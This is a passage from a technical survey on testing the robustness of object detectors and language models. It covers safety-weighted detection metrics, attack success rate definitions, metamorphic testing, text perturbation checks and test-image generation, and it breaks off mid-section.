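Average precision (AP), the standard score for object detectors, can be higher for the more dangerous of two detectors. For example, a scene might contain ten pedestrians, one stepping off the kerb 8 metres in front of the car and nine standing on a pavement 60 metres away. Detector A finds the nine distant pedestrians but misses the near one. Detector B finds the near one and seven of the others. Neither draws a false box, and every box fits almost perfectly. Detector A has an AP of 0.9 and detector B has 0.8, even though a car using detector A may hit the near pedestrian.

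One miss has an even smaller effect in a real test set. If the set contains 5,000 pedestrians, missing the near one lowers the AP for pedestrians by about 0.0002 and the mean AP over ten classes by about 0.00002.

mAP can also hide a loss of confidence. It depends on the order of the confidence scores, not on their size. If fog halves every score, the order and the mAP stay the same, but a car that ignores boxes with confidence below 0.5 will lose every object that used to score between 0.5 and 1. In one example from the wildfire study, noise lowered RT-DETR-l's confidence in a correct detection from 0.82 to 0.38. Testers should therefore also report misses and false positives at the confidence cut-off that the system will use.

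### Weighting errors by the danger they cause

The simplest correction is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance from the car. In the scene with ten pedestrians, the near one then has 45% of the total weight. Detector A's score falls to about 0.55, and detector B's rises to about 0.88.

Schreier and colleagues tested whether scores like this one predict how well a car drives. They ran 16 lidar-based detectors in the same simulated car, each over 36 routes, and compared each detector's scores with its collisions. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison from their earlier work. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with collisions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

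| Score | What it adds to plain AP | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP or mAP | Nothing | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes detection score | Errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Distance-weighted AP | Closeness to the car | 0.955 | – |
| NDS-USC | Whether the box covers the object as seen from the car | – | 0.925 |
| Average displacement error | Replaces AP with the change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |
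| Final displacement error | Replaces AP with the change in the path's end point | 0.653 | – |

Distance weighting gave the best prediction of collisions in the 16-detector study, but it predicted overall driving performance less well than plain AP did. Schreier and colleagues explain that distance weighting rewards cautious cars, which complete less of their routes. The differences between the metrics are also uncertain. With 16 data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.903 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.97, and the 16 detectors were only eight designs, each at two stages of training.

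NDS-USC accounts for the fact that box errors of the same size can differ in danger. A car may brake too late if its detector places the truck ahead one metre too far away, whereas it brakes early if the truck is placed one metre too close. Ordinary IoU can be the same for both errors. Liao and colleagues also used this idea in training, by giving more weight to the parts of each object nearest the car. In a system that both detects objects and plans a path, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the nuScenes detection score fell from 52.43% to 51.46%. A developer comparing only the detection scores would therefore have rejected the version with fewer collisions. However, the test used recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to the car.

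There is less evidence for weighting by object type. A pedestrian is easier to injure than a driver and can change direction suddenly. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a score based on the uncertainty of such movements. Neither of the two collision comparisons included a score weighted by type, so they do not show whether such a score would predict collisions better. Type also cannot replace position, because a pedestrian behind a wall is in less danger than a cyclist in the car's lane.

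Another approach is to calculate how hard the car would have to brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do this for each missed object. For a stationary object at distance R, a car travelling at speed v with a reaction time t needs a deceleration of:

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

If the detector misses an object 50 metres ahead, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at about 1.1 m/s² to stop in time, which is gentle braking. If the object is 10 metres ahead, the car must brake at 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. For objects that the detector reports but that are not there, Kaul and colleagues add up the speed the car would lose by braking for them.

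Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Their scores also showed differences between detectors that a count of errors did not. On one dataset, CenterPoint detected more nonexistent cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but those detected by AB3DMOT lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more total loss of speed. On a second dataset, the order reversed.

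Even the errors above the thresholds were mostly harmless. The calculation ignored lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars it placed in the critical group were outside the car's path, often by more than 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases to inspect, not to certify safety.

The most direct approach is to check whether an error changes what the car does. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a network to predict where the car will go. They ran it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their metric, PKL, measures the difference between the two predictions and is zero for a perfect detector. When PKL and standard scores disagreed about which errors were worse, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

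*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) later showed how much context can matter. One detector's mAP was similar when the car was stationary (0.49) and when it was moving slowly (0.51), but its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35.

However, agreement with human judgement is not evidence of fewer collisions. The two plan-based scores in the 16-detector study, neither of which was PKL, predicted collisions less well than plain AP. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), displacement errors did not correlate significantly with the driving quality of eight complete driving systems. A plan-based score also depends on the planner. If the planner tends to ignore pedestrians at the kerb, the score does not penalise a detector for missing them.

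### Four failures and their attack success rates

A perturbation can make a detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, give the wrong label or shift a box. These errors have different consequences. Missing a pedestrian can cause a collision, while a false detection can make the car brake suddenly in front of a lorry. Mean average precision (mAP) combines all four into one score. A wrong label counts as a miss in one class and a false positive in another, and a badly shifted box counts as both in the same class.

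An attack success rate for a detector therefore needs a definition for each failure:

| Failure | The attack succeeds if | Usual denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No box now matches an object that the detector found before | Objects found before the attack |
| Invented object | A new box matches no real object | Images |
| Wrong label | The object now has a wrong label, or the one the attacker chose | Objects found before the attack |
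| Shifted box | The label is right but the IoU has fallen below a stated threshold | Objects found before the attack |

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) uses separate rates for missed, invented and mislabelled objects. Two studies that observe the same failures can still report different rates if they use different denominators. Suppose 100 images each contain five pedestrians, the detector finds all of them, and an attack then hides one pedestrian in each of 50 images. The attack's success rate is 10% if measured per pedestrian and 50% if measured per image.

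Thresholds also vary. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) counts an attack as successful if a person carrying a printed pattern escapes detection. It uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, with a confidence cut-off of 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for those that accept class names as text. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) counts an attack as successful if the detector gives the object the attacker's chosen label, with an IoU above 0.3.

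Success rates of 40% and 60% from two studies do not show which attack is stronger unless both studies define success the same way. Suppose an attack leaves a correctly labelled box on a pedestrian, with an IoU of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.45. The pedestrian counts as missed if the IoU threshold is 0.5, but as detected if the IoU and confidence thresholds are both 0.3. If the attack also changes the label to "dog", one study may record a missed object and another a wrong label.

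Adversarial patches are printed patterns that mislead a detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that defences against them also lacked a common evaluation framework. It provides one that covers 11 defences, 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images.

### Traffic lights and the use of mAP as an oracle

mAP can also serve as a test oracle. TigAug alters labelled photographs of traffic lights in 12 ways. Four imitate weather (rain, snow, fog and lens flare) and three imitate camera effects (overexposure, underexposure and motion blur). The other five change the lights themselves, by switching their colour, moving them, adding more, rotating them or making them smaller.

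The metamorphic relation depends on how the image is changed. Adding fog should leave the detector's output unchanged, while turning a red light green should change the label from "red" to "green" in the same place. Requiring identical outputs would be too strict, because a box that moved by one pixel would count as an error. Lu and colleagues use mAP to judge whether the outputs agree, since it tolerates small shifts.

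Using mAP makes the oracle practical but coarse. Suppose a detector finds only the left of two lights in the original photograph and only the right one in the foggy version. Its mAP may be the same for both images, although the two outputs disagree about both lights. A fall in mAP over a whole test set also does not show which images caused it.

Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on two datasets and found that the alterations lowered mAP by 39.8% on average. On the larger dataset, LISA, YOLOv5's mAP fell from 0.615 to 0.422. Rotating the lights lowered mAP the most, by 63.9% on average, followed by motion blur at 63.5% and fog at 50.3%. Shrinking the lights lowered it the least, by 17.1%.

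The results on the other dataset, Bosch, show again why a ratio alone is not enough to compare detectors. The detector SSD kept about 65% of its mAP and YOLOv5 only 58%. But SSD's mAP fell from 0.057 to 0.037, while YOLOv5's fell from 0.283 to 0.163 and was still more than four times as high.

Problems with the altered images caused some of the failures. Human reviewers judged 27.9% of the altered LISA images unnatural, and in many of the unnatural snow and fog images, people could not see the traffic lights either. The motion-blur result is stronger evidence of a weakness in the detectors, because the reviewers judged fewer than 10% of those images unnatural.

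Retraining with altered images raised mAP on the altered test images by 67.5% on average and left performance on the original images about the same. The altered training and test images used the same 12 alterations at the same settings, so the gain may not extend to other conditions.

### Graded thresholds in a laptop-refurbishing robot

A detector can become less stable without making an outright error. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of stability in three YOLOv11 models that find screws for a robot at the Danish Technological Institute. A wrong detection can make the robot damage a laptop.

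Their tool, PROBE, searches for small, faint patches of colour that lower the detector's confidence and the IoU of its boxes. Between 10.4% and 26.3% of the patches it produced caused failures, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% for random search with the same computing budget. Wrong labels were the most common failure in the model trained only on black screws, at about 7.2 for every 40 altered versions of an image. In the model trained with screw fixtures as well, shifted boxes were the most common, at about 2.7 per 40.

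Isaku and colleagues then examined the patches that had not caused a failure. They graded each change in confidence or IoU as minor (up to 0.01), small (up to 0.05), moderate (up to 0.10) or large (above 0.10), and counted moderate and large changes as violations. Adding up their grades shows how the violation rate would change with a different threshold:

| Model and measure | Change above 0.01 | Change above 0.05 (their rule) | Change above 0.10 |
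|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only, confidence | 65.1% | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Black screws only, IoU | 70.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Screws and non-screws, confidence | 57.3% | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| Screws and non-screws, IoU | 75.0% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| With fixtures, confidence | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| With fixtures, IoU | 22.8% | 0.02% | 0.0% |

The model trained with fixtures is the most stable at every threshold. Which of the other two is more stable depends on the measure, since one has steadier confidence and the other has steadier boxes. How large the problem appears depends almost entirely on the threshold. For the first model's boxes, the violation rate falls from 70.4% at a threshold of 0.01 to 0.1% at 0.10.

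A test of all three models on the same 25 new images supports the ranking in the table. Patches made for each model caused failures in 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2% of cases, in the same order as in the table. The table's results alone could reflect easier images for some models, because each model was tested on images from its own training data, with only 71 for the model with fixtures.

Isaku and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to experts in the application. In one of their examples, a screw's IoU falls from 0.92 to 0.78. The detection is still correct under a 0.5 threshold, but the change is large on their scale. Whether it matters depends on how accurately the robot has to place its screwdriver, and the change in IoU measures placement error only indirectly. If a box moves from two pixels left of a screw to two pixels right of it, the IoU stays the same, although the screwdriver's target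 has moved by four pixels.

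## Measuring and testing the robustness of language-processing models

For images, a limit of 8 steps per pixel is easy to state and check. Text has no comparable unit, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Suppose a hospital uses a language-processing model to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine". A limit on the number of changed words would allow "I have chest pain" to become "I have no chest pain", which reverses the meaning by adding one word. The same limit might forbid replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack", which changes every word but keeps the meaning.

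Measuring distance inside a model does not solve the problem. Language models turn a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. However, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as highly similar. (Some proof tools do set a bound on embeddings, but most points within such a bound match no real sentence.)

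Testers have to define the perturbation set by meaning, so that it includes every version of a message that calls for the same answer. Nobody can list all of these versions, so testers have to check that each one they generate still calls for that answer.

### Kinds of text perturbation

Testers change text at four levels. The examples below all start from "I've had chest pain since this morning".

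| Level | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "I've had chest pian since this morning" | Too many typing errors make the text unreadable |
| Word | "I've had chest discomfort since this morning" | A near-synonym can be weaker or stronger |
| Sentence | The same message, plus "My daughter is visiting" | The extra sentence may matter to the answer |
| Paraphrase | "My chest has hurt since I woke up today" | The new wording may add or drop a fact |

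The paraphrase in the table has this fault, because the original message does not say that the pain began on waking.

Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, show that a test can change too many characters. For example, a model labels the review "Nothing - All good for purpose" positive, but labels it negative after a few typing errors. With more deletions the review becomes "Nohin! - All od fr purpe", and a wrong label on that text is weak evidence about the model's robustness.

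Hyun and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of inputs whose output changes, including wrong answers that become right. They multiply this rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts. If 10 of 30 outputs change, the rate is 0.33, and a similarity of 0.87 lowers it to 0.29. Garbled text with a rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. This adjustment works for garbled text, but it would barely lower the score for a change from "has" to "denies", even though that change reverses the meaning.

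### Checking that the meaning has stayed the same

A stricter check uses entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "I have severe chest pain" entails "I have chest pain", but the reverse is false, so a check in one direction would let a tester drop the word "severe". Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, have a model estimate the probability of entailment in both directions and take the lower figure:

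M(x, x′) = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x))

They accept a new text only if M is above a threshold. A second check rejects clumsy text by measuring how much less predictable the new version is to a language model.

Two of their examples show why the threshold is hard to set. Replacing "superb" with "good" in a film review scores 0.74, although "good" does not entail "superb". The change is still usable in a test of whether the review is positive or negative. Changing "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" scores 0.65, although it turns praise into criticism. A tester needs to know whether the correct answer has stayed the same, and entailment only approximates that.

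Rewording medical text requires more caution. Alkaeed and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 medical questions in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They kept a version if at least two of three entailment models predicted that it and the original question entailed each other, which left 1,776 of the 2,000. Two other language models and a clinician reviewed these, and 1,761 remained. The clinician saw only versions that had passed the entailment check, so it is unknown how many of the 224 rejected ones were valid. If the check tends to reject versions that differ more from the original wording, the final test is easier than real use.

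### Metamorphic relations

Even with a valid rewording, the tester may not know the right answer. A metamorphic relation avoids the need for one by comparing outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an input relation Rᵢ that implies an output relation Rₒ:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the model and x₁ to xₙ are two or more inputs. A test fails if the input relation holds and the output relation does not. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic, where x₁ = −x₂ implies x₁² = x₂². A tester can use this to check a program that squares numbers without knowing the correct outputs.

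The hospital's message sorter could use these two relations:

| | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Input relation | x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ | x₂ denies the symptom that x₁ reports |
| Output relation | f(x₁) = f(x₂) | f(x₁) ≠ f(x₂) |
| First message | "I have crushing chest pain" | "I have crushing chest pain" |
| Second message | "There is a crushing pain in my chest" | "I do not have crushing chest pain" |
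| Example of a violation | "Urgent", then "routine" | "Urgent" both times |

A model that labels every message "urgent" always satisfies the paraphrase relation but fails the negation relation. A model that swaps the urgent and non-urgent labels on every message satisfies both. The negation relation also applies to fewer messages, because negating one symptom does not always make a message non-urgent. For example, "I do not have chest pain, but I cannot breathe" is still urgent.

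The output relation also depends on the form of the model's answer. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a text is classified as positive or negative. That rule can be wrong if the model returns a score instead of a label. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" may rightly raise the score.

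### Templates and word-substitution attacks

CheckList, one of two methods from around 2020 that shaped this kind of testing, generates tests from templates. A tester might write "I have had [symptom] since [time]" and supply ten symptoms and five start times, which makes 50 messages. Some tests have known answers, while others require the output to stay the same or move in a stated direction after the input changes. The failure rate is the share of cases that fail, so 6 errors in 50 messages give 12%. According to Alkaeed and colleagues, CheckList helped its users find about three times as many bugs. However, the failure rate describes only the templates, so testers who don't think to include negation will not find failures that involve it.

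The second method searches for failures. A well-known word-substitution attack, TextFooler, works as follows:

1. Remove each word in turn and measure how much the model's score for the correct label falls.
2. Starting with the most influential word, try replacements with similar meanings.
3. Discard any replacement that makes the whole sentence too dissimilar from the original.
4. Stop when the label changes or no words are left to try.

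The failure rate for language models, as for image models, is the attack success rate. The TextFooler attack cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, by a factor of five to seven. Human judges found that 97% of the altered texts kept their meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues cite later work in which automated changes altered the meaning more often, despite high similarity scores.

### A study of 560,000 metamorphic tests

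Cho and colleagues carried out the largest study of metamorphic relations on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found usable relations in 44, and collected 191 relations covering 24 tasks. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the open-source tool in which they implemented 36 of these relations.

They tested GPT-4 (the November 2023 version), Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B. Newer models have since replaced all three. The tests covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. In total, they ran 561,267 tests, each comparing the outputs for an original text and at least one altered version.

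On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes at 21%. The rate varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%, than between models.

The texts came from datasets with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's answer to the original text was right. It was wrong in about 37% of tests, and in nearly three-quarters of those the relation still held, usually because the model repeated a similar mistake. In another 11% of tests, the model answered the original text correctly but the relation did not hold. Checking only the original text against its label would have missed these failures.

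### What false alarms do to a score

A violation is not always a failure of the model. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 violations by hand and judged about 60% of them to be real. (The results section of the same paper gives 967 and 62%.)

Suppose 1,000 tests produce 180 violations. If 60% are real, the model failed 108 tests and the other 72 are false alarms. Excluding the false alarms lowers the measured failure rate from 18% to 10.8%.

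False alarms also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an improved model reduces violations on the same tests from 180 to 150, and the same 72 are false alarms. Violations have fallen by 17%, but real failures have fallen by 28%, from 108 to 78. A model with no real failures would still have a violation rate of 7.2%.

The most common cause was a faulty change to the input. In one test, a misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. In other tests, the tool compared the outputs badly. It compared the meanings of free-text answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which did not always match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. Some questions also had several right answers, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I. Comparing outputs was not a problem when the task was to decide whether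 one statement follows from another, because that task has only three possible answers and the tool could compare them exactly.

Chen and Besenk report both the share of altered texts that change the model's output and the number of those texts that also pass entailment and fluency checks. They found that altering the words that most influence the output produced 2.3 times as many verified failures as altering words chosen by simpler methods. The models they tested were small, with at most about 500 million weights.

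### Choosing relations and auditing a sample

Cho and colleagues name four relations that gave few false alarms:

| Change to the input | Expected output | Violation rate | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | Same answer | 17% | 4 |
| Change the capitalisation | Same answer | 10% | 4 |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger sentiment | 21% | 1 |
| Swap two entities in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | Opposite relation | 80% | 1 |

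The evidence is much better for the first two. The inspectors checked at most three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, which gives up to 36 for a relation tested on four tasks but only nine for a relation tested on one. Even if all nine were real, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Cho and colleagues also suspect that their comparison method marked some valid answers as failures in the task that used the entity swap, so its 80% rate should be interpreted with particular care.

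Inspecting the same number of violations from each relation can also distort the overall share that are real failures. Suppose relation A produces 300 violations, of which 40% are real, and relation B produces 60, of which 80% are real. Equal samples would give an average of 60%, but only 168 of the 360 violations (120 + 48), or 47%, are real. The 60% in the Cho study is an average of this kind, so applying it to all the violations gives only a rough estimate.

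An engineer can audit a new set of tests as follows:

1. Draw violations at random from each relation separately.
2. Show reviewers both inputs, both outputs and the relation, and have two people judge some of the same cases to see how often they agree.
3. Record each case as a real failure, a faulty input change, a faulty comparison of outputs, or a relation that does not apply.
4. Multiply each relation's share of real failures by its number of violations, then add up the results.

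If reviewers judge 60 of 100 randomly chosen violations to be real, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 50% to 70%. They should also inspect some passing tests, since a faulty comparison can hide a failure.

Terragni suggests rerunning such tests whenever the model or its instructions change, and watching for a rise in the failure rate. False alarms matter less for this purpose if their number stays stable, which requires using the same set of altered texts each time.

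### Separating rewording from rerunning

A language model usually builds its answer by choosing one word or part of a word at a time at random, weighted by probability. The same message can therefore get different answers on different runs, and a tester who runs each wording once may mistake this random variation for sensitivity to wording.

Suppose the message sorter answers "urgent" in 90% of runs, both for a message and for its paraphrase. The rewording has no effect at all, yet one run of each will disagree with this probability:

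0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

If the paraphrase gets "urgent" in only half of its runs, the probability of disagreement rises from 18% to 50%. The increase of 32 percentage points is due to the wording. To measure it, the tester has to run both the original and the paraphrase several times.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested four models, giving each question in seven wordings and running each wording five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the disagreement rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated runs. In the exception, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which left little room for disagreement.

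Testers often try to remove run-to-run variation by setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable next word. This helps but does not guarantee identical answers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing personal details from patient notes, explains that rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs at temperature 0 differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings.

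Some services no longer offer the setting, as *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) reports for Claude Opus 4.7. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies another source of variation, the current date, which some services add to the model's instructions without showing it to the user. Two runs on different days may therefore have different inputs even if the tester's text is the same.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports two separate standard deviations, one over ten runs of the same wording and the other over 30 wordings at temperature 0. It leaves the first undefined if a model gives fewer than two valid answers in the ten runs, because a model that refused to answer would otherwise look perfectly stable.

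Rerunning failed tests is less useful for finding false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations nine more times, and 62% of them failed in at least six of the ten runs. But in the sample they had inspected by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty input change failed all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures, because a garbled question stays the same on every run.

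### Results for newer models

Faghih and colleagues also tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on up to six sets of questions and tasks. For each question they measured the share of wordings that the model answered correctly, A. From this they calculated two averages over all questions:

Reliable@k = average of Aᵏ
Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Reliable@k is the chance that a model answers all k randomly chosen wordings of a question correctly, and Access@k is the chance that it answers at least one of them correctly. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other 40 in none, while model B answers every question correctly in 60% of wordings. Both have an average accuracy of 60%. With five wordings, model A scores 60% on both measures, but model B scores 8% on Reliable@5 and 99% on Access@5.

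On a test of choosing and using software tools, GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had almost the same average accuracy. But GPT-5.4-mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, and 6.8 points behind when one was enough. The hospital's message sorter has to succeed on every wording, because a patient whose message it wrongly marks as routine will not know to rephrase it.

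Newer models also vary between runs. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked eight leading models to pick out the main themes in customer feedback. With Claude Opus 4.8 and the same 1,000 records, about 76% of the themes had no match in another run. Giving the model access to records already sorted into a fixed set of categories reduced this to about 10%. Bagal and colleagues measured only stability, and a system with fixed categories can repeat the same mistake every time.

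Models that carry out tasks, often called agents, need a different output relation, because two correct runs may take different steps. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares the final state, for example whether the right flight is booked for the right passenger. Changing the instructions lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Some of the changes added irrelevant details or corrections, so the fall is not due to paraphrasing alone. The test also used only 20 tasks and older models.

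### Medical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on their reworded medical questions. They read each answer directly from the model's probabilities, without random sampling, so run-to-run variation does not explain the changes.

Average and worst-case robustness again differed. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on only 7% of rewordings, but for 20% of questions at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes, and patients' wording can easily differ from doctors' in both ways.

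Neither medical training nor high accuracy ensured stability. On the harder set, a medical version of Qwen3 8B had the highest accuracy, 72%, but rewording changed whether its answer was right on 37% of questions, the most of any model. Qwen2.5 1.5B was the most stable, at 15%, but its accuracy was only 29%. Because a model that is wrong in every wording counts as perfectly stable, stability should be read alongside accuracy.

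Compressing the weights also made Llama 3.1 8B less stable. It was unstable on 20% of questions at 4 bits per weight, the level used in the main tests, and on 12% at 16 bits. A hospital that tests the full model and then installs a compressed one could therefore underestimate how often the installed model is unstable.

There is less evidence for larger models. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked both models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. They also asked each question in five versions that called for different styles of reasoning, again 30 times each. Average consistency scores were between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1.

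These scores are less reassuring than they look. Dalla Pria and colleagues rescaled embedding similarity so that 0 became 0.5, which turns a similarity of 0.86 into a score of 0.93. When comparing the five versions, they first averaged the embeddings of the 30 answers, which removes much of the run-to-run variation. So GPT-5's higher score across the five versions than across repeated runs of one question does not show that changing the question matters less than rerunning it.

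Embedding similarity can also miss the most important difference between two answers. One of the questions was whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe to eat. Two long answers could share almost all their wording and still disagree on that point.

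## Generating test images and checking that they are valid

Faulty changes to the input can cause false alarms in image tests, as they did in the tests of language models.

A generated image is a valid test only if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Does the image belong to the model's task? A classifier accepts any image of the right size, so a traffic-sign classifier will return the name of a sign even for a photograph of a cat.
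- Is its label still right? A generator that starts from a handwritten "5" may produce a perfectly clear "6". If the tester still expects "5", a correct answer will count as a failure.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, use "valid" more narrowly, to mean that a person can confidently give the image a label from the task's list. They measure separately whether the label has stayed the same. They also distinguish validity from realism, because a digitally altered picture of a dog can look unrealistic and still be recognisable as a dog.

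Five methods of generating images differ in what they need, what they optimise and what they return:

| Method | Needs | Optimises | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations | Labelled images and a list of effects | Nothing | Altered copies at stated severities |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Labelled images, a set of changes and access to the model's internal values | Coverage of the model's internal behaviour | Changed images that the model gets wrong |
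| Search over interpretable features | Measurable features and an editable description of each input | Closeness to failure for each combination of features | A map of failures by feature |
| Latent-space search | A generative model trained on similar images | Wrong answers, or near-ties between labels | New images close to the point where the answer changes |
| Simulation | Computer models of roads, objects and sensors | Whatever the tester chooses, such as collisions | Scenes with labels, and often the car's behaviour |

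Gradient attacks such as PGD also generate test images, but only within a pixel bound.

### Fixed transformations

The simplest method applies effects such as fog, blur or rotation to labelled photographs at chosen severities, as ImageNet-C and TigAug do. It suits claims about robustness to a specific condition, because the tester can report accuracy at each severity. However, it finds only the failures that testers thought to look for, and poorly chosen settings can produce unnatural images, as happened with TigAug.

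Some changes to a test image should alter the correct output. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models turn traffic rules into metamorphic relations. One relation is that adding a red light at the roadside should make a car approaching an intersection slow down. An image-editing model adds the light to a real driving scene. The system also has to pick a suitable scene, since a motorway photograph cannot be used to test a rule about school zones.

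### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is the repeated changing of inputs in search of failures. In the coverage-guided version, a score for how much of the model's internal behaviour the tests have exercised decides which changed images are worth developing further. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, use this procedure:

1. Put every test image that the model classifies correctly into a queue.
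2. Pick an image from the queue and change it, for example by adding rain or altering the contrast.
3. Run the model on the changed image, called a mutant.
4. If the answer is wrong, save the mutant as a failure.
5. If the answer is right and the mutant raises coverage, add it to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat for a set number of rounds or until the queue is empty.

Suppose the fuzzer lowers the contrast of a stop-sign photograph. The classifier still labels the image "stop", but the mutant raises coverage, so the fuzzer adds it to the queue. In a later round the fuzzer blurs this mutant, and the classifier labels it "speed limit 80". The error might not have occurred with either change alone.

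Because changes build up, fuzzing can find combinations of changes that nobody listed, but it can also make an image unrecognisable. Riccio and Tonella point out that some generators limit the size of each change but not the total. Fuzzing is a good choice when the tester has many labelled images and does not know where the model is weak. It is a poor way to estimate how often the model fails in use, because the search favours unusual images.

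### Search over interpretable features

A fuzzer returns a pile of failures without explaining what they have in common. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, developed a tool, DeepHyperion-CS, that sorts failures by features a person can understand. For handwritten digits, the features might be the thickness of the lines and their slant. These form the two axes of a grid, and an evolutionary search fills it in:

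1. Start with a varied set of digits and place each in the cell that matches its thickness and slant.
2. Choose a digit, favouring those whose descendants have filled more of the grid, and change its shape slightly.
3. Measure the new digit's features to find its cell.
4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it is closer to causing an error than the digit already there.

The finished map might show that the classifier fails on thin digits that slant to the left but handles digits with only one of these properties. A related tool, DeepAtash, searches for many failures in one chosen cell. This helps when a deployed system encounters a combination of features that was rare in its training data.

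Feature search is the right choice when engineers need to know which conditions cause failures, but it takes more preparation than fuzzing. Experts have to define the features, work out how to measure them and describe the input in a form that a program can edit, such as a digit drawn as a set of curves. Zohdinasab's third tool, DeepTheia, extracts features automatically and changes images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. However, when Zohdinasab asked software engineering experts to compare explanations from several methods, including feature maps, they found none of them useful in 28% of cases.

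### Searching a generative model

A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Changing the code alters the content of the picture, such as the shape of a digit, instead of adding noise to its pixels. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, search for the point where a classifier changes its answer:

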